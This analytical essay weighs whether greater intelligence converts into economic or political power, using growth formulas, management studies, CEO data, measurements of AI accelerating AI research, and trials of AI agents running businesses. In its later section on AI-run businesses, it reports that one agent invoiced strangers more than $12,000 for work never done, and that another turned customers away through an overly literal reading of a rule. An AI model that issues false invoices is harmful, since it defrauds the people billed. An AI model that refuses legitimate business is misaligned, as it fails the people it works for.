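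Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. Both firms use AI for short-term work, so the fully AI firm is ahead only if its leader can find long-term strategies that people could not, like a chess program that sacrifices its queen for reasons no human can follow. Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would work in an unpredictable world, or that a board would follow them blindly. They also note that chief executives tend to score lower on intelligence tests than doctors.

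They claim only that this is more likely true than false, and they concede that an AI leader might have a superhuman intuition it could not explain. Their division of labor is also not so clear-cut, since science often needs long-term vision, as one reader of the essay pointed out. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman made it work. A research program, like a corporate strategy, is harder to test than a bridge.

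### Strategy without long forecasts

A more basic objection is that a strategist doesn't have to predict everything. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what an AI could foresee but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting humanity. In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter argues that a good planner would make plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Professional pinball players do this by catching the ball with the flippers, aiming it at ramps where its path is predictable, and avoiding the parts of the board where it bounces around.

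Fast adaptation can also replace foresight. Suppose errors double every two days. If an organization commits to a plan for 20 days, a small initial error grows about a thousandfold. If it measures again and corrects the plan every two days, the error at most doubles before each correction. This works for setting prices or moving supplies, but not for building a dam, which is expensive to revise halfway through.

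Another approach is to make many bets at once. If each of ten independent projects has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds, and nobody has to predict which. But the organization must be able to afford all ten.

Keeping options open can be worth more than a forecast. For example, a firm might have to choose between two technologies that are equally likely to win. If it will earn $100 million for backing the winner and nothing otherwise, choosing now is worth $50 million on average. If it can pay $10 million to delay the choice until the winner is clear, it will make $90 million.

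These replies show that unpredictability doesn't make strategy useless. They are weaker evidence that a more intelligent strategist would win, because people also know how to diversify and wait. Barak and Edelman's human chief executive could use all of these methods with AI advisers. The AI firm would gain an advantage if it noticed changes sooner or found cheaper options, and if waiting for a person to approve each correction slowed its rival down. That advantage would come from making thousands of short-term decisions well, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

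Small advantages in such decisions can compound. Suppose a trader makes even-money bets, wins 52% of them and stakes 4% of the available money each time. After 1,000 bets, the trader will typically have a little more than twice the original sum. A trader who wins 54% and stakes 8% will typically have about 25 times the original sum. The extra two percentage points of accuracy hardly matter in a single bet, but their effect compounds until the bets become large enough to move the market.

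Compounding requires many similar decisions, quick results and gains that the winner can reinvest. A retailer that sets thousands of prices a day meets these conditions fairly well. A government deciding whether to go to war does not, because it rarely makes such a choice and one bad outcome may leave it with no resources for the next one.

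## The capital, labour, experiments and time that intelligence needs

A drug company that correctly predicts which compound will work still has to make the drug, give it to patients and wait for the results. Laboratories, staff, data and time are complementary inputs, meaning things intelligence needs in order to have an effect. If an organization becomes more intelligent while these inputs stay the same, they limit what it gains. Two formulas, one from computing and one from economics, show how tight the limit can be.

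### Speeding up part of a project

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of experiments. If thinking becomes ten times faster, it takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if thinking became instant, the experiments would still take 20 days, so the project could run at most five times faster.

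Amdahl's law gives the general rule. If thinking takes a share p of the time and becomes s times faster, then:

Speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The returns to better thinking fall quickly. After the first tenfold improvement, experiments take up 71% of the remaining time, so a second would save only another 7.2 days.

The law assumes that nobody changes how the work is done, but a laboratory with much better thinkers would probably not run the same 20 days of experiments. It might run fewer or replace some with simulations. The second formula allows for such changes.

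### How easily intelligence replaces other inputs

Let I be intelligence and X be everything else that the work needs, with both equal to 1 at the start. If the two matter equally, economists often write output Y as:

Y = (½ I^r + ½ X^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is high for two brands of flour and close to zero for trucks and drivers. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, the formula becomes the square root of I × X. The table shows how output changes if intelligence rises and everything else stays fixed.

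| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Intelligence × 10 | Intelligence × 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |

In this model, the conversion elasticity stays at 0.5 when σ = 1, however intelligent the organization becomes. When σ = 0.5, it starts at 0.5 but falls to 0.09 after a tenfold gain in intelligence, as the returns to intelligence saturate.

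The formula also implies that making intelligence abundant could strengthen the people who control what remains scarce. In a competitive market, each input earns a share of income equal to its elasticity. At σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in intelligence would leave its suppliers with 9% of the income and give 91% to the owners of laboratories, machines and land.

### Weak links

Many economists think that low elasticities are common. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) describes production as a chain of tasks that is only as strong as its weakest link. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones notes that each of us has 100 million times more transistors on a desktop computer than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Growth speeds up a lot only when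 machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

Software, for example, makes up about 2% of US output. With an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of free software would make the country only about 2% richer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to American economic history. They find that, within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people, so a task's productivity grows faster once it is automated. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. They still forecast modest effects from AI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes their figures of output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that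 might become detectable some time after 2100.

Those figures are preliminary, and they depend on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. History is a poor guide to that pace if AI can learn new tasks much faster than earlier machines could.

Weak links also make destruction easier than production, because an attacker only has to break one link in a chain that a builder needs to keep whole. Jones gives the example of someone hacking the financial system with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering. Intelligence may therefore bring the power to do damage well before it brings comparable power to build.

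### Factories and computers

Some weak links are in how people organize work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories gained from electricity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

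At first, many factory owners replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then use single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to abandon one that still worked.

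Firms also needed years to get much of the benefit of computers. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms in *Computing Productivity* (2003). Over one year, computers added about as much to output as they cost. Over five to seven years, they added up to five times as much, which Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed to the time firms needed to change their processes and organization.

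People who regard AI as a "normal technology", one that will take decades to change the economy, rely partly on this history. It shows that a firm can buy a powerful tool without benefiting from it, and that good management matters. It is weaker evidence about how long AI will take, because an AI system can help redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do. The AI system can draw up the new layout and train the staff, though it cannot make the owner pay for a new building.

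### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the "marginal returns to intelligence" depend on what else is available, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asks what would still limit them.

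One limit on what intelligence can achieve is the speed of the outside world, since cells take days to grow and clinical studies take years. Another is a lack of data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and a superintelligence might do little better. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People also impose constraints through laws, habits and institutions. Physical laws set further limits, such as the minimum energy that computation requires.

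Amodei expects the other inputs to limit what superhuman AI can do at first, and expects the AI to find more and more ways around those limits over time. He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

His main example is biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. A small number of people make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could be used to edit genes.

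The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because the right idea is easy to pick out in hindsight. In the 1990s CRISPR was one of many unexplained features of bacteria, and biologists lacked much of the DNA data they later used to work out its purpose. Better reasoning might have shortened the delay, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI, so he has an interest in high estimates.

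### Getting around bottlenecks

Both formulas hold the other inputs fixed, but a sufficiently intelligent organization can often get more of them or use them better. An aircraft maker can simulate thousands of wing designs and build only the few that look best. A biologist may find a way to use cells in a dish for experiments that used to require live animals. A firm that makes good decisions can earn or borrow money to buy equipment. Amodei expects AI to direct people and laboratory robots much as a senior scientist directs graduate students.

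Even modest success at this would change the result. With σ = 0.5, a tenfold increase in intelligence multiplies output by 1.8, and unlimited intelligence only doubles it. If the tenfold increase also doubled the supply of everything else, output would be 3.3 times as high.

AI can also take over tasks that previously only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes this from doing the same tasks more efficiently. In its model of AI research, tasks are complements, as in Jones's work, but the share that only people can do shrinks as the technology improves. The bottleneck that looks fixed in Amdahl's law would shrink too. If better methods cut the 20 days of experiments in the earlier example to 10, the maximum speed-up would double from five to ten.

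These replies are strongest over long periods. A simulation is only as good as the measurements behind it, so someone has to run real experiments to check it. A better design for a particle accelerator may save years, but a construction crew still has to dig the tunnel. Money can quickly buy time in existing laboratories, but building new ones takes longer. Whether intelligence will overcome a bottleneck therefore depends partly on how soon it must do so.

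### Can researchers replace computing power?

AI research is an unusually good test because it has two main inputs, labor and computing power, or compute. Researchers think of ideas and write code, but they need compute to find out which ideas work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily one input can replace the other, using estimates of staff numbers, wages and compute costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If labs responded by using far more compute per employee, that would suggest the two inputs can easily replace each other.

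Whitfill and Wu's estimate of how easily labour and compute substitute for each other depended on how they measured experiments. When they used the raw amount of compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are good substitutes. But as AI models grow, an experiment close to the size of the largest models needs more compute. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many of these experiments a lab could run, the elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and experiments perfect complements.

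The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and had to assume that research always used a third as much compute as training.

The elasticity also affects whether AI could rapidly improve itself on a fixed supply of chips. If it is below 1, compute limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Progress could speed up indefinitely only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because in that case a constant number of human researchers could have caused an intelligence explosion without AI.

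### How much AI speeds up AI research

*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomized trial by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a model, using either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The task suits AI well because anyone can check the result by timing the script. The trial compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

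Companies' own figures are larger but harder to interpret. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts that this is equivalent to giving every employee four hours for each hour worked.

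People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, recalls a trial from the previous year in which AI slowed software developers by about 20%, though they thought it had sped them up by about 20%. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

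Kwa also used the substitution formula to work out what eight times as much code implies. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If coding and their other work were perfect complements, they could at most have doubled their code, because extra code would be useless without more of everything else. An eightfold rise therefore rules out perfect complements. For any elasticity of substitution between 0.5 and 2, it implies that researchers get about 2.8 times as much done. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job and some of the extra code is barely useful. Other people at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

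The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

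The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower.

If AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it has probably sped up researchers' work by much more, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding those methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 1, speeding up labor alone raises output only by the square root of the speedup,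 so labor would have to become four to nine times faster. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

If ten times the labor would produce twice the progress, the conversion elasticity would be about 0.3. But Cotra reached the tenfold figure by assuming that experiments limit progress, so it isn't evidence that they do. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold speed-up, which is consistent with the estimate but has the usual problems of self-assessment.

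Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit for that acceleration. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but labs also use compute to test ideas. Once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If that is right, much of the gain came from increasing compute for experiments, which complements intelligence.

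METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot properly check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. People still do some of the most important work. In April, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment, and METR reported in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself.

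Compute is probably the easiest to buy of the things that limit AI research. Kwa estimates that compute is tripling every year, which would multiply total research input by about 1.6 each year even if researchers became no more productive. A lab with AI as capable as its rivals' but no money for chips would fall behind.

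## What better-run firms gain

Some firms get far more out of the same inputs than others. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes four times as much per worker as one at the 10th. Part of the gap comes from having more machinery, but even after economists allow for such differences, the better plant is almost twice as productive. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2015) cite these figures in *Management as a Technology?* and argue that management is an important part of the explanation.

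Firms are good for studying the benefits of organizational intelligence because there are many thousands of them and they keep accounts. But economists have mostly measured management practices, such as whether a plant tracks its own performance. These practices only partly overlap with organizational intelligence, and only some of the studies can show that the practices cause success.

### A survey of American factories

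In the largest study, *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey about 35,000 manufacturing plants on their practices in 2010. They repeated the survey for 2015. The law required plants to answer, and about three quarters did. Sixteen questions covered monitoring, targets and incentives. One asked how often the plant tracked its performance, from "never" to "hourly or more frequently". Another asked whether managers were promoted for ability or for things like family connections. Each plant's score was the average of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 18% of plants scored at least 0.75, and 27% scored less than 0.5.

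The monitoring questions come closest to organizational intelligence, because they are about how a plant collects information and uses it to improve. The bonus questions are less relevant. A plant could track everything hourly, draw foolish conclusions and still score well. However, the score mostly avoids the circularity problem, since a plant can score well without being profitable. The results were very similar without the questions that might depend on output.

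Differences in management accounted for about 22% of the productivity gap between firms at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Spending on research and development (R&D) accounted for the same share, the proportion of employees with a college degree accounted for 16%, and spending on information technology accounted for 12%. These shares overlap, and the four factors together accounted for 44% of the gap, leaving more than half unexplained.

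Well-managed plants were also more likely to survive. Over five years, 11.8% of plants closed. A plant whose management score was one standard deviation (0.17 points) higher was 3.1 percentage points less likely to close, and its workforce grew about 7% faster. Management was much more closely related to survival among young plants, perhaps because the worst-managed plants fail early, leaving fewer of them among the old ones.

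These figures are correlations, and Bloom and colleagues say they don't show that better management caused the better results. Plants that scored ten points higher on management (out of 100) had, on average, 14.5% more output per worker. Among plants in the same industry with similar capital, materials and education, the difference was only about 2%. Within the same plants from 2010 to 2015, a ten-point rise in score was associated with a 0.8% gain.

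Those smaller figures may be too low, because the scores are unreliable. The Census Bureau mistakenly sent reminders to some plants that had already replied, and at about 500 of them a different person filled in and returned a second survey. The two sets of answers often differed, which implied that about half of the variation in scores was error. Random error makes the link between management and productivity look weaker than it is, and correcting for it roughly doubled the estimate.

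### What happened when consultants came

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) gives better evidence of cause and effect, from a small experiment covering 28 textile plants in 17 Indian firms. Researchers gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants and compared them with plants that did not get it. Productivity at the plants that adopted the new practices rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and inventories shrank. Within three years, the changes led the firms to open more plants.

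The plants that got help were chosen at random, so the help probably caused the gain. The consultants taught practices and did not make anyone cleverer, but the researchers concluded that the firms had not adopted these profitable practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Knowing more was therefore valuable to these firms, at least once someone had helped them apply it in the factory.

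Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the plants in 2017, nine years after the experiment began. They report in *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2018) that the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted. The most common reasons given included managers leaving and directors not having enough time. But the plants that had received consulting were still better managed and performed better than the others. Many of the practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms.

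When management practices spread slowly, a firm keeps its advantage longer, though imitation is stronger in some markets than in this one. The American survey suggests that people carry practices from one firm to another. Bloom and colleagues compared counties that had won a large new plant with counties that had narrowly lost one. Management improved at existing plants in the winning counties, but only in industries that often exchanged managers with the new plant's industry. This comparison supports a causal claim much better than the survey's overall correlations do, because the winning and losing counties were both serious candidates.

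### Two kinds of company IQ

Mendelson's organizational IQ is closer to intelligence than the management score is, because it measures how a firm handles information and makes decisions. He found that IQ was more strongly linked to financial success in businesses with a faster "clockspeed", where products and conditions change more quickly. One would expect this if intelligence matters, because a firm in a slow business can keep using what it learned years ago. Similarly, Bloom and colleagues found in their survey that strict management was more strongly linked to productivity in industries with a lot of R&D and patents, although they had wondered if it might dull creativity.

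Mendelson's result is a correlation from a single industry. Some of it may arise because profitable firms can afford better information systems, which would raise their organizational IQ.

Anne Marie Knott, a professor of management, uses "IQ" in a different sense. Her paper *R&D/Returns Causality* defines it as the percentage by which a firm's output rises when its own R&D rises by one percent. This elasticity measures how research spending, rather than intelligence, converts into output. Knott calculated it for every publicly traded US firm that did R&D, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *How to tell if a company has a high IQ*. A firm whose research pays off has a high IQ by definition, so the measure cannot show that smart firms do better.

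Knott's measure is more useful for studying how firms learn from each other. The popular theory of absorptive capacity held that a firm must do its own research to understand what its rivals discover. Knott found no sign of this once she allowed for differences in IQ between firms. Spending more on R&D did not make a firm better at using rivals' work, and the firms that got the most from their own research got less from other firms' research.

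If inventing and absorbing are separate abilities, a single score for a firm's intelligence could mislead. In Woolley's study, by contrast, groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. But the leading firms may have less to learn from others. Knott asks what a company that does half of its industry's research could learn from companies that each do 5%. Such a company might absorb little even if it were very good at absorbing.

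### What a better chief executive adds

When a firm replaces its chief executive, the person making the decisions changes but most of the firm stays the same. *CEOs and firm performance* (Koren, Orbán and colleagues, 2025) uses records of all Hungarian firms and their chief executives from 1992 to 2022. Switching to a better chief executive raised a firm's performance by 3%, and switching to a worse one lowered it by 2%.

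Good chief executives are hard to distinguish from lucky ones, especially since many do not stay long. Even if all chief executives were identical and firms' results varied at random, someone who labeled the bosses of the good years "better" would find that firms did well under better bosses. Koren and colleagues dealt with this by inventing leadership changes at firms where the boss had stayed. Any apparent effect of an invented change must be noise, so the researchers could compare it with the apparent effect of real changes.

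This design is meant to measure the causal effect of "quality", which the researchers infer from how firms perform. Quality could include charm, contacts or hard work as well as good judgment, and whether leaders with higher cognitive scores do better is a separate question. The model also assigns strategic decisions to the owners and only operational decisions to the chief executive, so the 3% doesn't include everything a brilliant owner might contribute.

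Even so, 3% is small compared with the 17% gain in India. The comparison is rough, because the Indian firms started without many basic practices and the settings are very different. But teaching working routines to a whole plant may well be worth more than having a somewhat better chief executive. Small differences can still add up over time. Changes of chief executive accounted for about 30% of the growth in productivity differences between Hungarian firms during their first ten years.

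### From productivity to market power

A productive firm makes more with what it has, but to gain power over a market, it also has to take customers from other firms. *Management as a Technology?* measures how often this happens, using surveys of more than 10,000 firms in 30 countries.

If a country has two equally large firms with management scores of 4 and 2, its average score weighted by size is 3. If the better firm instead has three quarters of the market, the weighted average is 3.5, even though neither firm is better managed than before. Bloom and colleagues found that about a fifth of the differences in management between countries came from better-managed firms having larger market shares in some countries than in others. The United States had the highest weighted average. The one-fifth figure compares countries, so it does not mean that a well-managed firm gains a fifth of its market.

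Competition seems to turn good management into market share. Where competition was stronger, average management was better and well-managed firms were larger relative to the rest. In the Indian textile industry, badly managed firms survived. The researchers thought this was because good firms could not expand without more of their managers' time. The same knowledge can therefore bring very different amounts of power, depending on how easily customers can switch and better firms can grow.

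Some firms grow to dominate their industries. David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied these "superstar firms" in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, using US census data going back to 1982. They found that sales became more concentrated in a small number of firms. The industries where concentration rose most had faster productivity growth and the largest falls in workers' share of income. Most of the fall in workers' share came from sales moving to firms where it was already low, not from a fall at the average firm. Autor and his colleagues think technology and globalization increasingly push sales toward the most productive firms.

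Concentration could also rise because large firms keep rivals out. *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2019), by Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon, finds evidence for both explanations in different periods. In the 1990s, price competition became tougher and the leading firms became more productive, which fits the superstar account. After 2000, concentration came with higher prices, lower investment and higher barriers to entry. Both explanations can be true if a firm can win its position by being better and then hold it by keeping rivals out.

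The dispute is hard to settle because economists usually measure productivity with revenue. A firm that charges more because it has no competitors looks more productive, even if it makes no more goods. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their own measure includes some of this effect, so part of the apparent benefit of good management could come from market power that the firm already had. Neither side in the argument about superstar firms measured management or intelligence, and a firm may be highly productive for other reasons, such as owning a valuable patent or being very large.

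### Firms that adopt AI

Few executives have so far noticed much difference from buying AI, which might seem a quick way to make a firm more intelligent. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms used AI. Nine in ten executives said it had not affected productivity or employment at their firm over the past three years. The executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three. The interviews took place between November 2025 and January 2026, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, so the answers reflect almost none of the progress since then.

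*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) studies large American companies that have built AI into their business processes. Their share rose from 1% in 2022 to 5.7% in 2025, and technology companies made up two thirds of the most advanced adopters. Adoption had no significant link with revenue per employee. In the technology sector, it was related to Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. Investors may expect AI to pay off later, but the paper makes no causal claims.

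Other researchers have found gains. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, describes a study of European and American firms between 2019 and 2024, which estimated that adopting AI raised labor productivity by about 4%, mostly in large firms. The gain came through "capital deepening", or more capital per worker. The review also describes causal evidence from US Census data that older establishments lose money on AI in the short run before they gain, as the history of electric motors and computers would suggest.

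Well-run firms may also be the first to adopt AI, which would make AI look more useful than it is. French research cited in *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) suggests that this explains most of the productivity advantage of firms that use AI. Firms that developed their own AI were an exception. That would fit the idea of a rent, since rivals cannot buy a system that another firm built for itself the way they can buy a chatbot. Or perhaps only unusual firms try to build one.

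All of these studies measure whether firms use AI, and a firm can use AI without making better decisions.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Researchers have also let AI agents run small businesses by themselves, and the best agents do quite well in simulations. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs, each model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* describes a 500-day simulation of a startup that begins with $1 million. Most of the fourteen models failed, and many went bankrupt, but Claude Fable 5 ended its best run with $47 million, so results in that simulation depended heavily on the model.

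Real businesses have been harder. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop at Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. In a second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. By then Anthropic had switched to newer models, but it had also given Claude software to track customers and see what the shop had paid for its stock. One of the most useful changes was making Claude check prices and delivery times before it gave a quote.

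So much changed at once that nobody can say how much of the improvement came from smarter models and how much from better procedures. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which seems to have helped less. The chief executive cut discounts by about 80%, but it also tripled refunds, and it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. A supervisor like this adds the drawbacks of hierarchy without catching many mistakes.

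An AI-run café in Stockholm had trouble with memory. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the agent arranged permits, suppliers and job advertisements, while people made the coffee. In about a month the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on setup. The agent bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and on some days it forgot to order bread in time. An Andon Labs employee suggested that the agent lost track of old orders once they no longer fitted into the text it could read at one time. In Mendelson's terms, the café lacked a reliable shared memory.

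Newer models have not yet solved the problem. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) described giving seven agents each $300 and a computer, and telling them to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and the researchers voided them.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, three of the strongest public models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. They had bank accounts, websites and email, and 77 hours to make a profit. All 15 businesses lost money. The table uses figures from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*.

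| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra won by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned customers away because it read the rule about delivering within 24 hours too literally. Fable found things people would pay for, such as same-day funeral programs and energy-code reports for builders, but it spent about $2.50 for every dollar it took in.

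Fable's weak point was turning visitors into customers. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover what it spent. Anyone running an unknown website with no reviews would struggle to persuade people to buy, and the agents had no time to build a reputation.

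The test had no human contestants, and few new businesses run by people would make a profit in their first 77 hours either. It is weak evidence of what an AI could do with a year, an established brand and a budget for trying things that fail. The losses also exclude the cost of running the models, which in Bottleneck Labs' experiment was about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else.

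## Whether the most intelligent people end up in charge

If intelligence readily converted into power, we might expect the most intelligent people to run the largest companies and governments. The Nordic countries have unusually good data on whether they do. Their armies have given recruits cognitive tests since the 1940s and 1950s, and according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, the tests are meant to measure ability independently of education. While service was compulsory, most men took a test long before they could have led a company or government. Researchers can compare those scores with the same men's jobs and incomes decades later.

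The scores are easiest to compare in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About 16% of people are more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 740 is more than three above.

### Chief executives

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, each man had taken a cognitive test covering reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical comprehension. A psychologist had also interviewed him and scored his "noncognitive ability", which includes persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

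The median chief executive of a large company, with at least $1.3 billion in assets, was in the top 17% for cognitive ability, and fewer than a fifth were in the top 5%. Their incomes ranked much higher. The median was in the top 0.1% for income, and Adams and colleagues put the median in the top 0.2% for pay in a 2014 draft.

Adams and colleagues found that noncognitive ability predicted who became a chief executive better than cognitive ability did, and that height was also a predictor. On all three traits combined, the median large-company chief executive was in the top 5%. But more than a hundred times as many managers had a better combination than that median and did not run a large company during the seven years studied.

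Large companies may pay a lot for slightly better judgment, because a decision that raises profits by 1% is worth $10 million to a company with $1 billion in profits. But the three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that large-company executives received.

Founders who ran their own companies scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations lower on these traits than chief executives of nonfamily companies. Hired executives have to persuade a board to give them power, whereas founders have to build their own position. Boards may select more strongly than markets do for the kind of intelligence that tests measure, or founders may make up for lower scores by being more willing to take risks.

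### Politicians

Barak and Edelman reproduce average scores for several Swedish occupations from a study by Dal Bó and colleagues. The scale runs from 1 to 9, with 5 as the average, and each point is half a standard deviation.

| Occupation (men) | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
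| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

Doctors scored higher than any group of leaders, although the chief executives of the largest companies earned three times as much. Among leaders, however, those with bigger jobs scored higher. Members of parliament scored higher than mayors, and executives with more employees scored higher than those with fewer.

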